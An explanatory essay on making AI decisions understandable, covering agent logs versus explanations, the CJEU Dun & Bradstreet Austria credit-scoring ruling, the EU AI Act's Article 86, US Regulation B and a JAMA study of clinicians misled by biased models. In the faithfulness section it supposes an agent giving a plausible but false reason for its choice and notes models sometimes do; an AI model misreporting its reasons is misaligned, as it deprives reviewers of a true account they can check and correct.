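# Making AI decisions understandable to people, beyond keeping logs

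## What separates a record of a decision from an explanation of it

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who use these systems or are affected by them. Much of its early work dealt with systems that make one decision at a time, such as assigning a credit score or labeling an image. AI agents pose a harder problem. They carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line, and the software around them usually records every step. A person can have the whole record and still not know why the agent made its choices, what options it rejected, or whether it was right.

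An invented case shows the gap. On 3 March a small manufacturer asks its purchasing agent to order 400 aluminium brackets from an approved supplier and to keep the cost down. The software writes six lines:

```
09:14:02  search_catalog  item="bracket AL-40" qty=400   results=7
09:14:09  get_quote       supplier=A  total=EUR 2,940    lead_time=12d
09:14:11  get_quote       supplier=B  total=EUR 3,180    lead_time=5d
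09:14:15  read_file       /projects/line3/schedule.xlsx  status=ok
09:14:31  create_order    supplier=B  qty=400            status=confirmed
09:14:33  send_email      to=purchasing                  status=sent
```

Every line is true and no action is missing. The buyer who opens the file next morning can see that the agent spent €240 more than it had to, and can start guessing. Perhaps delivery time mattered. Perhaps the agent had some doubt about supplier A. It opened the project schedule, but the line gives no hint of what it took from there. Now suppose the buyer gets this instead:

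> The agent ordered from supplier B for €3,180 rather than supplier A for €2,940 because B can deliver by 8 March and A only by 15 March. The instructions gave no deadline, so the agent treated the 10 March assembly start in the project schedule as fixed. If assembly can wait until 15 March, supplier A is the better choice and saves €240.

The buyer knows that on Monday assembly was delayed by a week. After reading the three sentences, the buyer can change the order with a phone call, but with only the six lines, they would first have to work out that a deadline was involved.

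The six lines are a *log*, meaning a record of the agent's actions that software, not the agent, writes as they happen. Many people use the word more broadly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) applies it to any record generated in using an AI system, including the model's own commentary and step-by-step reasoning. The narrow sense is useful because it distinguishes a record of what the agent did from the agent's own account. If an agent writes "I checked the schedule", a reviewer needs a record the agent did not write to find out whether it did.

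A *trace* is what a reviewer can see of a run: logged actions together with the agent's commentary, step summaries or screenshots. A *report* is the agent's own final message about what it did and what resulted, which for the brackets might be only "Ordered 400 units from B." An *explanation* gives a particular reader the reason a decision came out as it did. The reader matters because an auditor who suspects the firm of favouring supplier B would get little from the three sentences above. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes what different readers need: developers want detailed trajectories and error states, auditors want permissions and policy versions, and an outsider affected by the action may need only that one action, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected.

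The main criteria for judging an explanation are whether it is comprehensible and whether it is faithful. It is *comprehensible* if the intended reader can use it, in the time available, to predict, check or contest the decision. It is *faithful* if it accurately describes the process that produced the decision, rather than just sounding plausible.

### Complete but unreadable, readable but false

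A text can be complete or understandable without being both. If an AI purchasing agent compares three hundred suppliers and reads all their terms of sale, its log will run to tens of thousands of lines. The log will be complete, but no buyer will get through it. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that turns long traces into short narratives. Length was also a problem for software in the paper's experiments. A language model given only the raw trace and a simple request for an explanation failed to produce one for 99 of 548 runs, even with twenty attempts at each. Some traces, together with the instructions, came to more than 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and hit the limit of the researchers' service plan.

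The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose the agent picked supplier B only because B stood higher in the catalogue, then wrote the three sentences about delivery dates because they sounded sensible. The account would be just as clear, every price and date in it would be correct, and comparing it with the log would reveal no errors. If the agent had instead claimed that supplier A was out of stock, the comparison would expose the falsehood, because the second line of the log contains A's quote. Checking an account against a log works well for catching false statements about what happened, but much less well for catching false reasons, which language models sometimes give.

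Vineis and colleagues use "faithful" to mean true to the trace, which is a more modest standard than true to the process, though still a useful one. Their system breaks the user's goal into separate requirements and tracks, step by step, whether the agent behaved as if each requirement was settled and whether anything in the trace supported that. It labels a requirement "ungrounded" if the agent treated it as settled without evidence. For twelve runs of one type of agent, its structured summaries matched on average 90% of what a human annotator had independently extracted from the traces. A language model that filled in the same form in one go matched under 8%, on eleven runs. The scoring was strict, with any discrepancy in an entry counted as an error. Despite the large gap in scores, both outputs had the same neat format.

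In a case like the brackets, this kind of check could miss the assumption that decided the order. In these experiments, the list of requirements came from the user's goal before the first step, so a deadline that the user never mentioned would probably not be on it.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) distinguishes an explanation from a *justification*, which gives grounds for thinking a decision good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. A sensible-sounding reason that played no part in the choice is a justification. Such a justification can still be useful. If the buyer needs brackets by 10 March, B was the right supplier however the agent chose it. The problem comes with the next order, when nothing is urgent and the agent again picks whichever supplier is listed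 higher in the catalogue.

### Testing whether a reader has understood

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tests of an explanation. In the first, which they called forward simulation, people get an explanation and a new input and predict the system's output, whether or not that output would be correct. In the second, people see an input, the system's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, the buyer could be asked which supplier the agent will pick for 200 hinges next week if A is €100 cheaper but slower and no job is waiting for the hinges. The buyer could also be asked what would have made the agent choose A for the bracket order.

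Such a test needs a baseline, since a reader may predict well without any explanation. For example, a reader could guess that an agent told to save money usually takes the lower quote. The protocol in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore collects each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement.

People can predict what an algorithm will do without knowing how it works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed sorted by one of the algorithms, with no information about the method, then predicted which of two new posts it would place higher. The results roughly matched the researchers' expectation that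 people would succeed only when the algorithm tracked a concept they would recognise, the concept was a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applied it much as they would themselves. People could predict even a large language model's rankings if all three conditions held, but they did little better than chance if one failed, even with algorithms as simple as counting certain words.

So the size of a mechanism doesn't determine whether people can understand it. But being able to predict an agent's decisions doesn't always show understanding either. A buyer who has noticed that the agent always picks B can predict the next order perfectly without knowing why the agent picks B.

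A more demanding test is whether the reader can find an error. In the bracket case, the error is a stale date in a spreadsheet, and the three sentences put it where the buyer will see it. Popowski and colleagues point out that earlier research found predicting an AI system and catching its mistakes to be distinct tasks, so a good result on one doesn't establish a good result on the other. People can also misread the explanation itself. A hurried buyer might mistake 10 March for the delivery date B had promised and object to the wrong thing. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) criticizes the usual evaluations for not directly establishing whether users understood the explanation correctly. Those evaluations check whether users can simulate a model, detect its errors, decide more accurately or rely on it appropriately.

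Contesting a decision takes more than understanding it. A person also needs grounds for objecting and someone with the power to change the outcome. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and policy sources about agents, looking for the parts of a system that let people answer for its actions. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way for a user or an affected person to challenge an action was clearly visible in only one. They chose sources rich in technical detail and could count only what those sources disclosed, so companies may well have complaint procedures that the documents don't mention. Even so, the gap suggests that people who write about agents think monitoring is more worth describing than ways to challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo argue that accountability needs a forum that can question, judge and require correction,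 and that a log is at most evidence for that forum to consider.

None of these tests measures whether the reader feels informed, and there's a good reason to leave that out. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to do an unfamiliar task, choosing the age at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension to get the most money overall. Everyone did ten practice rounds and saw the right answer after each. A third of them also got explanations with real information about what determines the best age. Another third got what the researchers call placebic explanations, which look explanatory but add no new information. The rest got no explanation. Everyone then did ten test rounds without help.

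People who received the real explanations made smaller errors than those who received the empty ones, and they earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Their advantage in raw error over the group with no explanations fell just short of statistical significance. The empty explanations had no measurable benefit, yet people rated the two kinds as equally satisfying. The researchers supplied the explanations, which concerned pensions, so the experiment differs from a case where an agent describes its own work. But if satisfaction ratings didn't differ between informative and empty explanations in this setting, they are unlikely to be a better guide in a harder one.

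*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) also cites comparative work in which how explainable a system seemed to people correlated strongly with how much they trusted it, but only modestly with how accurately they did the task. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reviews research on counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. People consistently feel that these explanations help them understand more, but only some studies measure a gain. The paper's own experiment did find a gain when the explanation gave a range of values instead of a single one, although people still had trouble reproducing the AI's decisions. The last sentence of the bracket account similarly gives a range, since any assembly start from 15 March onwards would do.

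The mismatch is older than AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Chromik and colleagues later found something similar with explanations of an AI system. Shymanski and colleagues note that people in that study rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. The same caution applies to the study by Vineis and colleagues, in which human raters and a language model scored the narratives for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and overall quality. Faithfulness can be checked against the trace, but high scores on the other three measures show that the raters liked the text, not whether a buyer could use it.

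### Why this rather than that

An explanation that can't include everything has to include the right things, and philosophers have studied which those are for much longer than computer scientists have. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, began from the difference between knowing that something is so and understanding why. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, he gives the example of a trusted computer adviser who tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented. You now have an excellent reason to believe it but no idea why it happened, and the bracket log leaves the buyer in the same position.

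*Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) treats understanding why something happened as simply knowing more about what caused it. But most causes explain nothing to the person asking. Lipton gives the example of students who begin their excuses for late essays with the Big Bang, which doesn't impress him. Similarly, oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but people normally want to hear only about the spark.

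Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else. He calls this alternative the foil, and it determines which cause is relevant. For example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It may not explain why India had a famine and other countries did not, since they could have had a drought too. That answer may lie in the government's failure to store food. Lipton's rule is that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The later paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes this rule and develops it with formal causal models.

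In the bracket order, approval is one cause of the choice, because supplier B would not have got the order without being on the approved list. But A is on the list too, so under the rule approval can't explain why the agent chose B over A. Delivery by 8 March can, because A can't match it. If the question were why the agent chose B over a supplier C who delivers just as fast, the delivery date would no longer explain the choice. The buyer would need to hear about price, quality or whatever else set B and C apart.

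Lipton acknowledged that real alternatives usually differ in several ways at once, and that some of those differences favor opposite choices. He left open what a good explanation should include in such cases. They are common in purchasing, and it seems wrong to omit the differences that count against the choice. An account that mentioned B's speed but not A's price would satisfy the rule, but the buyer couldn't use it to judge whether seven days were worth €240.

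Miller brought these ideas into AI research. He argues that people expect one or two causes rather than the full set, and use the contrast to select them. His example is a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, it's enough to say that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. A full explanation of the label "spider" with no contrast would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers. Miller adds that causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, and that explaining is a social act that depends on what the explainer thinks the other person already believes. He calls extracting and displaying a chain of causes "causal attribution", which is not necessarily an explanation, because a lay reader can't be expected to interpret the chain. Giving someone a log is not necessarily an explanation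 either, for much the same reason.

The contrast also limits how far an explanation has to go. Lipton observes that one can always ask a further why, but that an answer can be good even if the next why goes unanswered. The buyer, for example, doesn't need to know why supplier A takes twelve days.

The foil can be hard to identify because people tend to ask "why B?" without naming the alternative they expected. In the brackets example, the buyer asked for low cost, so the natural foil is the cheapest approved supplier. In other settings, a system may have to ask what the person expected or infer it from what is normal. Agents that comment on each step do not necessarily solve this problem. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that participants liked having an explanation beside every step of a spreadsheet agent's work but often found it insufficient. One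 complained that the agent never explained "why it chose that [specific] option" when there had been several, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions.

Philosophers disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. In *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, Shan describes some who hold that every scientific explanation is contrastive, others who hold that none really is, and others who think the dispute is about words. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions have no foil and require an unbroken causal chain as an answer. An engineer debugging the purchasing agent may be asking that sort of question, and the log could be what the engineer needs. The buyer's question has a foil, but experiments are needed to find out whether answering it in those terms leads to better decisions.

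A short explanation is easier to use than a log but also easier to distort, because whoever picks the one or two causes can pick flattering ones. Miller notes that if the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve the explainer better than the true cause, and that the explainer's goals then differ from those of the person who wanted to understand.

### What it costs to read the record

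Giving people everything and letting them choose what to read doesn't avoid that risk. Herbert Simon explained why in a 1971 essay, and Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints its central passages. Information uses up attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the burden falls on the person who receives the information, not on whoever produces it. A new information system therefore relieves an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. An AI agent that does a day's work but produces a day's reading doesn't provide that relief.

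The time needed to read a record is easy to estimate. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. A transcript of 150,000 words is long but realistic. By the usual rule of thumb, it is about 200,000 tokens, which is smaller than the largest inputs Vineis and colleagues encountered.

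150,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 630 minutes, or about 10.5 hours

A fast reader within the normal range needs a little over 8 hours, and a slow one needs more than 14. These estimates assume ordinary prose, and people are unlikely to read file paths and error codes any faster.

A reviewer who delegated the task to save time is unlikely to spend more than five minutes reading the transcript. At 238 words a minute, that covers 1,190 words, or 0.8% of it, and the fast reader gets to 1%. Reading all of it in five minutes would require 30,000 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites a review which concluded that anything above 1,000 is impossible without a severe loss of understanding. Skimming at 1,000 words a minute would still cover only about 3%. If the decisive step is in one short passage, a reviewer who starts at a random point and reads at 238 words a minute has less than a one in a hundred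 chance of finding it.

The three sentences about supplier B take about 16 seconds to read. A person or a system has to reduce the transcript to that length, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that it may well be the same system that did the work. That system would then supply the explanation, the checks and the statement of confidence for its own actions.

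## A refused phone contract and what the EU's top court counts as an explanation

A credit score should be easier to explain than an agent's work, since the rule behind it may fit on a page. But a customer in Vienna spent more than five years disputing what kind of explanation she could demand from the company that scored her.

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments, had rated her too poor a risk in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

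The firm had told CK little beyond her score and that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in producing it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand how the firm had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the firm gave her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, declined to do so because it said the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

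The information CK received showed that her credit standing was very good, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's account did not match the facts. The statement about equal weighting was therefore hard to use and possibly untrue.

To work out what the firm should hand over, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed four items as a minimum:

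1. the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula that produced the score;
3. the value that CK received for each factor;
4. the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, for example the income band that earns a given number of points.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check these items, so the firm was to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before hers and the six months after. If the formula was genuine, it should fit those scores too.

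### How the Court reasoned

The case depended on three articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If a company may make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." Article 12(1) requires the answer to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

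CK brought her claim against the scoring firm, not the phone operator that turned her down. Such a claim is possible because the Court held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. The Court had put the Vienna case on hold for about a year to wait for that judgment.

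The Court began with the wording of the GDPR (paragraphs 40 to 43). The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to significant information. The English "meaningful" can suggest that the information is both intelligible and worth having. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, drawing on the Czech and Polish versions, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles."

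The Court then read Article 15 together with the rules on form in Article 12 (paragraphs 44 to 50) and considered the purpose of the right (paragraphs 51 to 58). People need the information mainly so that they can use Article 22, and they can't contest a decision properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear, so a sensible account of how firms usually score people wouldn't be enough.

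In paragraph 59, the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A log falls under the detailed description of steps, so a firm could give CK a perfect record of the calculation and still owe her an explanation.

The Court did not address every item on the expert's list. Paragraph 61 supports the first item, since the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and a complicated calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. Under paragraph 59, providing the formula alone is not enough. The paragraph doesn't prohibit a company from supplying one, and because it refers to a *complex* formula, a short points table that an ordinary applicant can follow might well be sufficient.

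In paragraph 62 the Court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court presented this counterfactual explanation as one acceptable form, not as a requirement. In paragraph 65 the Court addressed the contradiction in CK's file. If the Vienna court establishes that the result the firm gave CK differed from the result of the profiling actually carried out, the firm must explain the difference.

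The firm also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion (paragraph 75). A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant sees. The expert's list of other people's scores would have to go through the same procedure. The firm can therefore use trade secrecy to keep the formula from CK, but not to refuse all explanation.

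### A toy credit score

An invented score shows what the Court's distinction means in practice. Suppose a lender uses this rule:

```
score = 320
      + 0.05 × net monthly income in euros
      + 10   × completed years at current address
      − 20   × open loans
      − 50   × missed payments in the past two years

accept if score is 400 or more
```

Anna earns €2,400 a month, has lived at her address for one year, has two open loans and has missed one payment. Her score is

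320 + 120 + 10 − 40 − 50 = 360

and the lender refuses her. Someone comfortable with arithmetic could learn a great deal from the formula, because it contains the answer to every "what if" that Anna might ask. A real score may combine hundreds of inputs whose effects depend on one another, and then printing the formula helps nobody without a computer. Telling Anna that the lender gave all four factors equal weighting would be no use in either case. She couldn't calculate a score from it, and she couldn't tell which fact had hurt her.

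A counterfactual explanation would look like this:

> Your score was 360 and the minimum is 400. If you had not missed a payment in the past two years, your score would have been 410 and we would have accepted you.

The explanation takes a few seconds to read. Anna can check whether she really missed a payment, and if the record is wrong, she has grounds for a complaint. She also knows one thing that would have changed the outcome, without having seen the formula. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell emphasized that last advantage when they proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in a 2017 paper on this part of the GDPR.

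Their method treats the explanation as a search. If *x* stands for Anna's data and *f* for the score, the task is to find other data *x′* that are as close to *x* as possible while still passing:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 400

The measure of closeness, *d*, is difficult to set because someone has to decide how many euros of income are as big a change as one missed payment. The table lists four changes, any one of which would have been enough for Anna. One loan, one missed payment or two years at an address each count as one unit of distance, and the table uses two different rates for converting income into distance.

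| Change that would have been enough | New score | Distance if €1,000 of income is one unit | Distance if €500 of income is one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment instead of one | 410 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Income of €3,200 instead of €2,400 | 400 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| No open loans instead of two | 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Five years at the address instead of one | 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The closest alternative is a higher income with the larger unit and a clean payment record with the smaller one. Anna and the score are the same in both columns, yet she would come away with a different idea of why the lender refused her. There are also combinations, such as paying off one loan and earning €400 more. All these explanations are true, so choosing which to give her requires another criterion.

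The lender makes that choice, and it has interests of its own. Suppose the real rule starts at 360 points instead of 320 and subtracts 40 for living in Anna's district. Her score is still 360, and every row of the table is still correct. But the table now has a fifth row, in which Anna lives in another district, scores 400 and gets the loan. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning the district can tell her about the missed payment instead without saying anything false.

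Part of the reply is to give several counterfactuals, as Wachter and her colleagues recommended. A lender could choose them by what the applicant can do about them, telling Anna about the loans, which she can pay off, before telling her to wait four years at the same address. But this rule would leave the district out of the explanation because Anna can't easily move, even though it may be the best reason to contest the decision. The duty in paragraph 61 is a better safeguard here. If the lender must also name the personal data it used, it has to mention the district, and Anna can ask how the district affected her score.

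Another difficulty is that changing one fact in a score can change others. Anna might act on the statement about income by taking a job in another city that pays €3,200. Moving there would reset her years at the address to zero, and her new score would be 390. The statement was true of the formula but poor advice for Anna. A careful lender would add that the other facts have to stay the same, and would give a margin where it could.

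### Checking an explanation without the formula

Anna also has no way of knowing that the counterfactual is true. Suppose the rule really starts at 300 and a missed payment costs only 30 points. Her score is again 360:

300 + 120 + 10 − 40 − 30 = 360

Without the missed payment her score would be 390, so the lender would still have refused her, and the sentence she received is false. She can't tell this from the information she has. If she waited two years for the missed payment to drop out of the record and applied again, two more years at her address would also have added 20 points. She would get 410, exactly the score the lender had mentioned, and conclude that it had told her the truth.

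The expert's comparison list was meant to solve this problem. The toy rule has five unknown numbers, the starting value and the four weights. The data and scores of five people who are different enough would be sufficient to work out all five, and a sixth person's would test the result. Scores without the data behind them would show much less. With the data, Anna could expose a false formula, but she would also see strangers' loans and missed payments, and the lender's formula would no longer be secret.

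An online calculator that let applicants change their inputs would run into a similar conflict. It would be easy to use and show Anna many counterfactuals instead of one. But because she already knows her own score, she could also work out the whole toy formula from four queries, each changing a single input. She would also have to trust that the calculator ran the same rule as the one that refused her.

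The Vienna court had asked directly whether the information must be full enough for CK to check it. The Court described the explanation she was entitled to and left the protected material to authorities and courts. This division of labour is reasonable in principle. An authority with access to the lender's system could enter Anna's data without the missed payment and see within minutes whether the score came out at 410 or 390. The GDPR lets supervisory authorities demand the information they need for such a check.

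CK's case is the strongest reason to doubt that this works for ordinary applicants. The regulator and a court both agreed with her in the first round, but the firm still sent her nothing new. Few people would keep going for that long over a phone contract. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, calls for explanations without a request whenever an automated decision significantly affects a consumer, and for reasoned refusals within a short, fixed time. These changes would reduce the delay, but Anna would still be unable to tell 410 from 390.

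### What the AI Act adds, and whether it applies yet

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for recording what a system does, helping the company that uses it understand the output, and explaining a decision to the person affected. All three concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Act covers only AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. It probably doesn't cover a points table that people wrote by hand, like Anna's, whereas the GDPR doesn't distinguish between AI and handwritten rules.

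Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records can serve as evidence in an investigation, but they give Anna nothing to read. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the deployer, the Act's word for the organisation that uses a system, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker's instructions must describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The drafters evidently did not expect even professionals to understand the logs without instructions.

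Only Article 86 is addressed to someone in Anna's position. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

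BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86, which uses the same word for much the same purpose. That seems right about how clear an explanation must be. But the Court tied its standard to the right to contest an automated decision under the GDPR, and Article 86 refers to the decision's "main elements", not the procedure actually applied, so a deployer could argue that it has to give less detail.

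In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act. For stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, it moved the start of the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12 and 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 stayed the same. Formally, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since that day.

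In practice, Article 86 may apply to almost nothing at first. The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), a transitional rule. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Any credit-scoring system in use in December 2026 was in service before then. Read literally, the rule exempts its operators from the whole Act, including Article 86, until such a change, which may never come. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one.

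Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, had already warned that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). She was speaking about the high-risk rules in general, but the words "this Regulation" are broad enough to include Article 86 too.

A second obstacle is that Article 86 applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6(2), which makes the systems in that annex high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A company could argue that no system has that legal status until December 2027.

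The wording of Article 111(2) favours the company, but an applicant can argue that the exemption shouldn't cover Article 86. The preamble to the Omnibus attributes the delay to missing standards and national authorities that weren't ready, and describes the transitional rule as sparing unchanged systems from new requirements and certification. A bank doesn't need standards, a national authority or certification to tell Anna why it refused her, and lawmakers could have put Article 86 on the list if they had wanted to postpone it. However, a preamble can't override the articles that follow it. Although Article 86 is in force, someone relying on it today against a system already in use should expect to lose unless a court reads the exemption narrowly.

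For someone like CK the question hardly matters, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does, and according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect is likely to be limited for similar reasons. The people who lose out are those whose loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, because they may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 was the provision most likely to help them.

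### The American alternative

US lenders follow an older, more specific rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must state the specific main reasons for it or tell the applicant how to obtain them. These requirements apply whether a person or a program made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that they apply even if a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to understand, and the statute contains no exception for complicated models.

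In the notice, the lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score, so "360 out of a required 400" would not be enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that one year was too short. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Anna would get a short list of reasons without asking for it, but she wouldn't be told what would have changed the result.

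The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed. Suppose those people average 115 points for income, 25 for time at their address, −30 for loans and −20 for missed payments, which brings their score to 410. Anna is 30 points behind them on missed payments, 15 on time at her address and 10 on loans, so the lender gives those three reasons. She is 5 points ahead on income, so the lender leaves it out of the notice, even though earning €800 more a month would have got her the loan.

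The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. If they earn €3,200 on average, Anna is 40 points behind on income, and income could move to the top of her list of reasons. Regulation B doesn't require either method, so the lender still chooses which true reasons to give her.

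## Clinicians shown why a flawed diagnostic model reached its answer

Unlike Anna, who can't overrule her lender, a doctor can ignore an AI model's diagnosis, provided the doctor can tell that it's wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour, then a computer science doctoral student at the university, and her colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal *JAMA* that tested whether this kind of review works when the model is flawed.

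The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe difficulty breathing. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have more than one. For each patient, the clinicians saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged each of the three causes separately.

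Each participant reviewed nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, the first two had no AI input and set a baseline, six included a model's predictions, and one included advice from a fictional colleague. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia.

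The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see an explanation too. The explanation was a heatmap, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, the colour fell on areas unrelated to the disease, such as an old patient's less dense bones. Jabbour said the team thought these heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

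| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73% |
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 | 76% |
| Accurate model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 | 64% |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups would have done far better by ignoring the AI. Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing diseases patients didn't have.

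The experiment was an online survey, so no patient was at risk, and the participants were younger than the average clinician. Other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better, but such a model is supposed to help people who treat patients, as the participants do.

### What the heatmap left out

The heatmaps correctly showed that the biased models were using the wrong parts of the X-ray. But clinicians still had to notice that the coloured area had nothing to do with pneumonia, conclude that the model was responding to something other than an infection, and then discount a prediction that looked plausible because many 80-year-olds with breathing trouble do have pneumonia. The heatmap didn't explain why the model chose pneumonia rather than heart failure, or show its actual rule about age. A sentence stating that rule would probably have been much easier to reject, though the experiment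 didn't test one.

A clinician who recognised a bad prediction still had to make the diagnosis from the symptoms and test results without the model, which is the work the model was meant to save.

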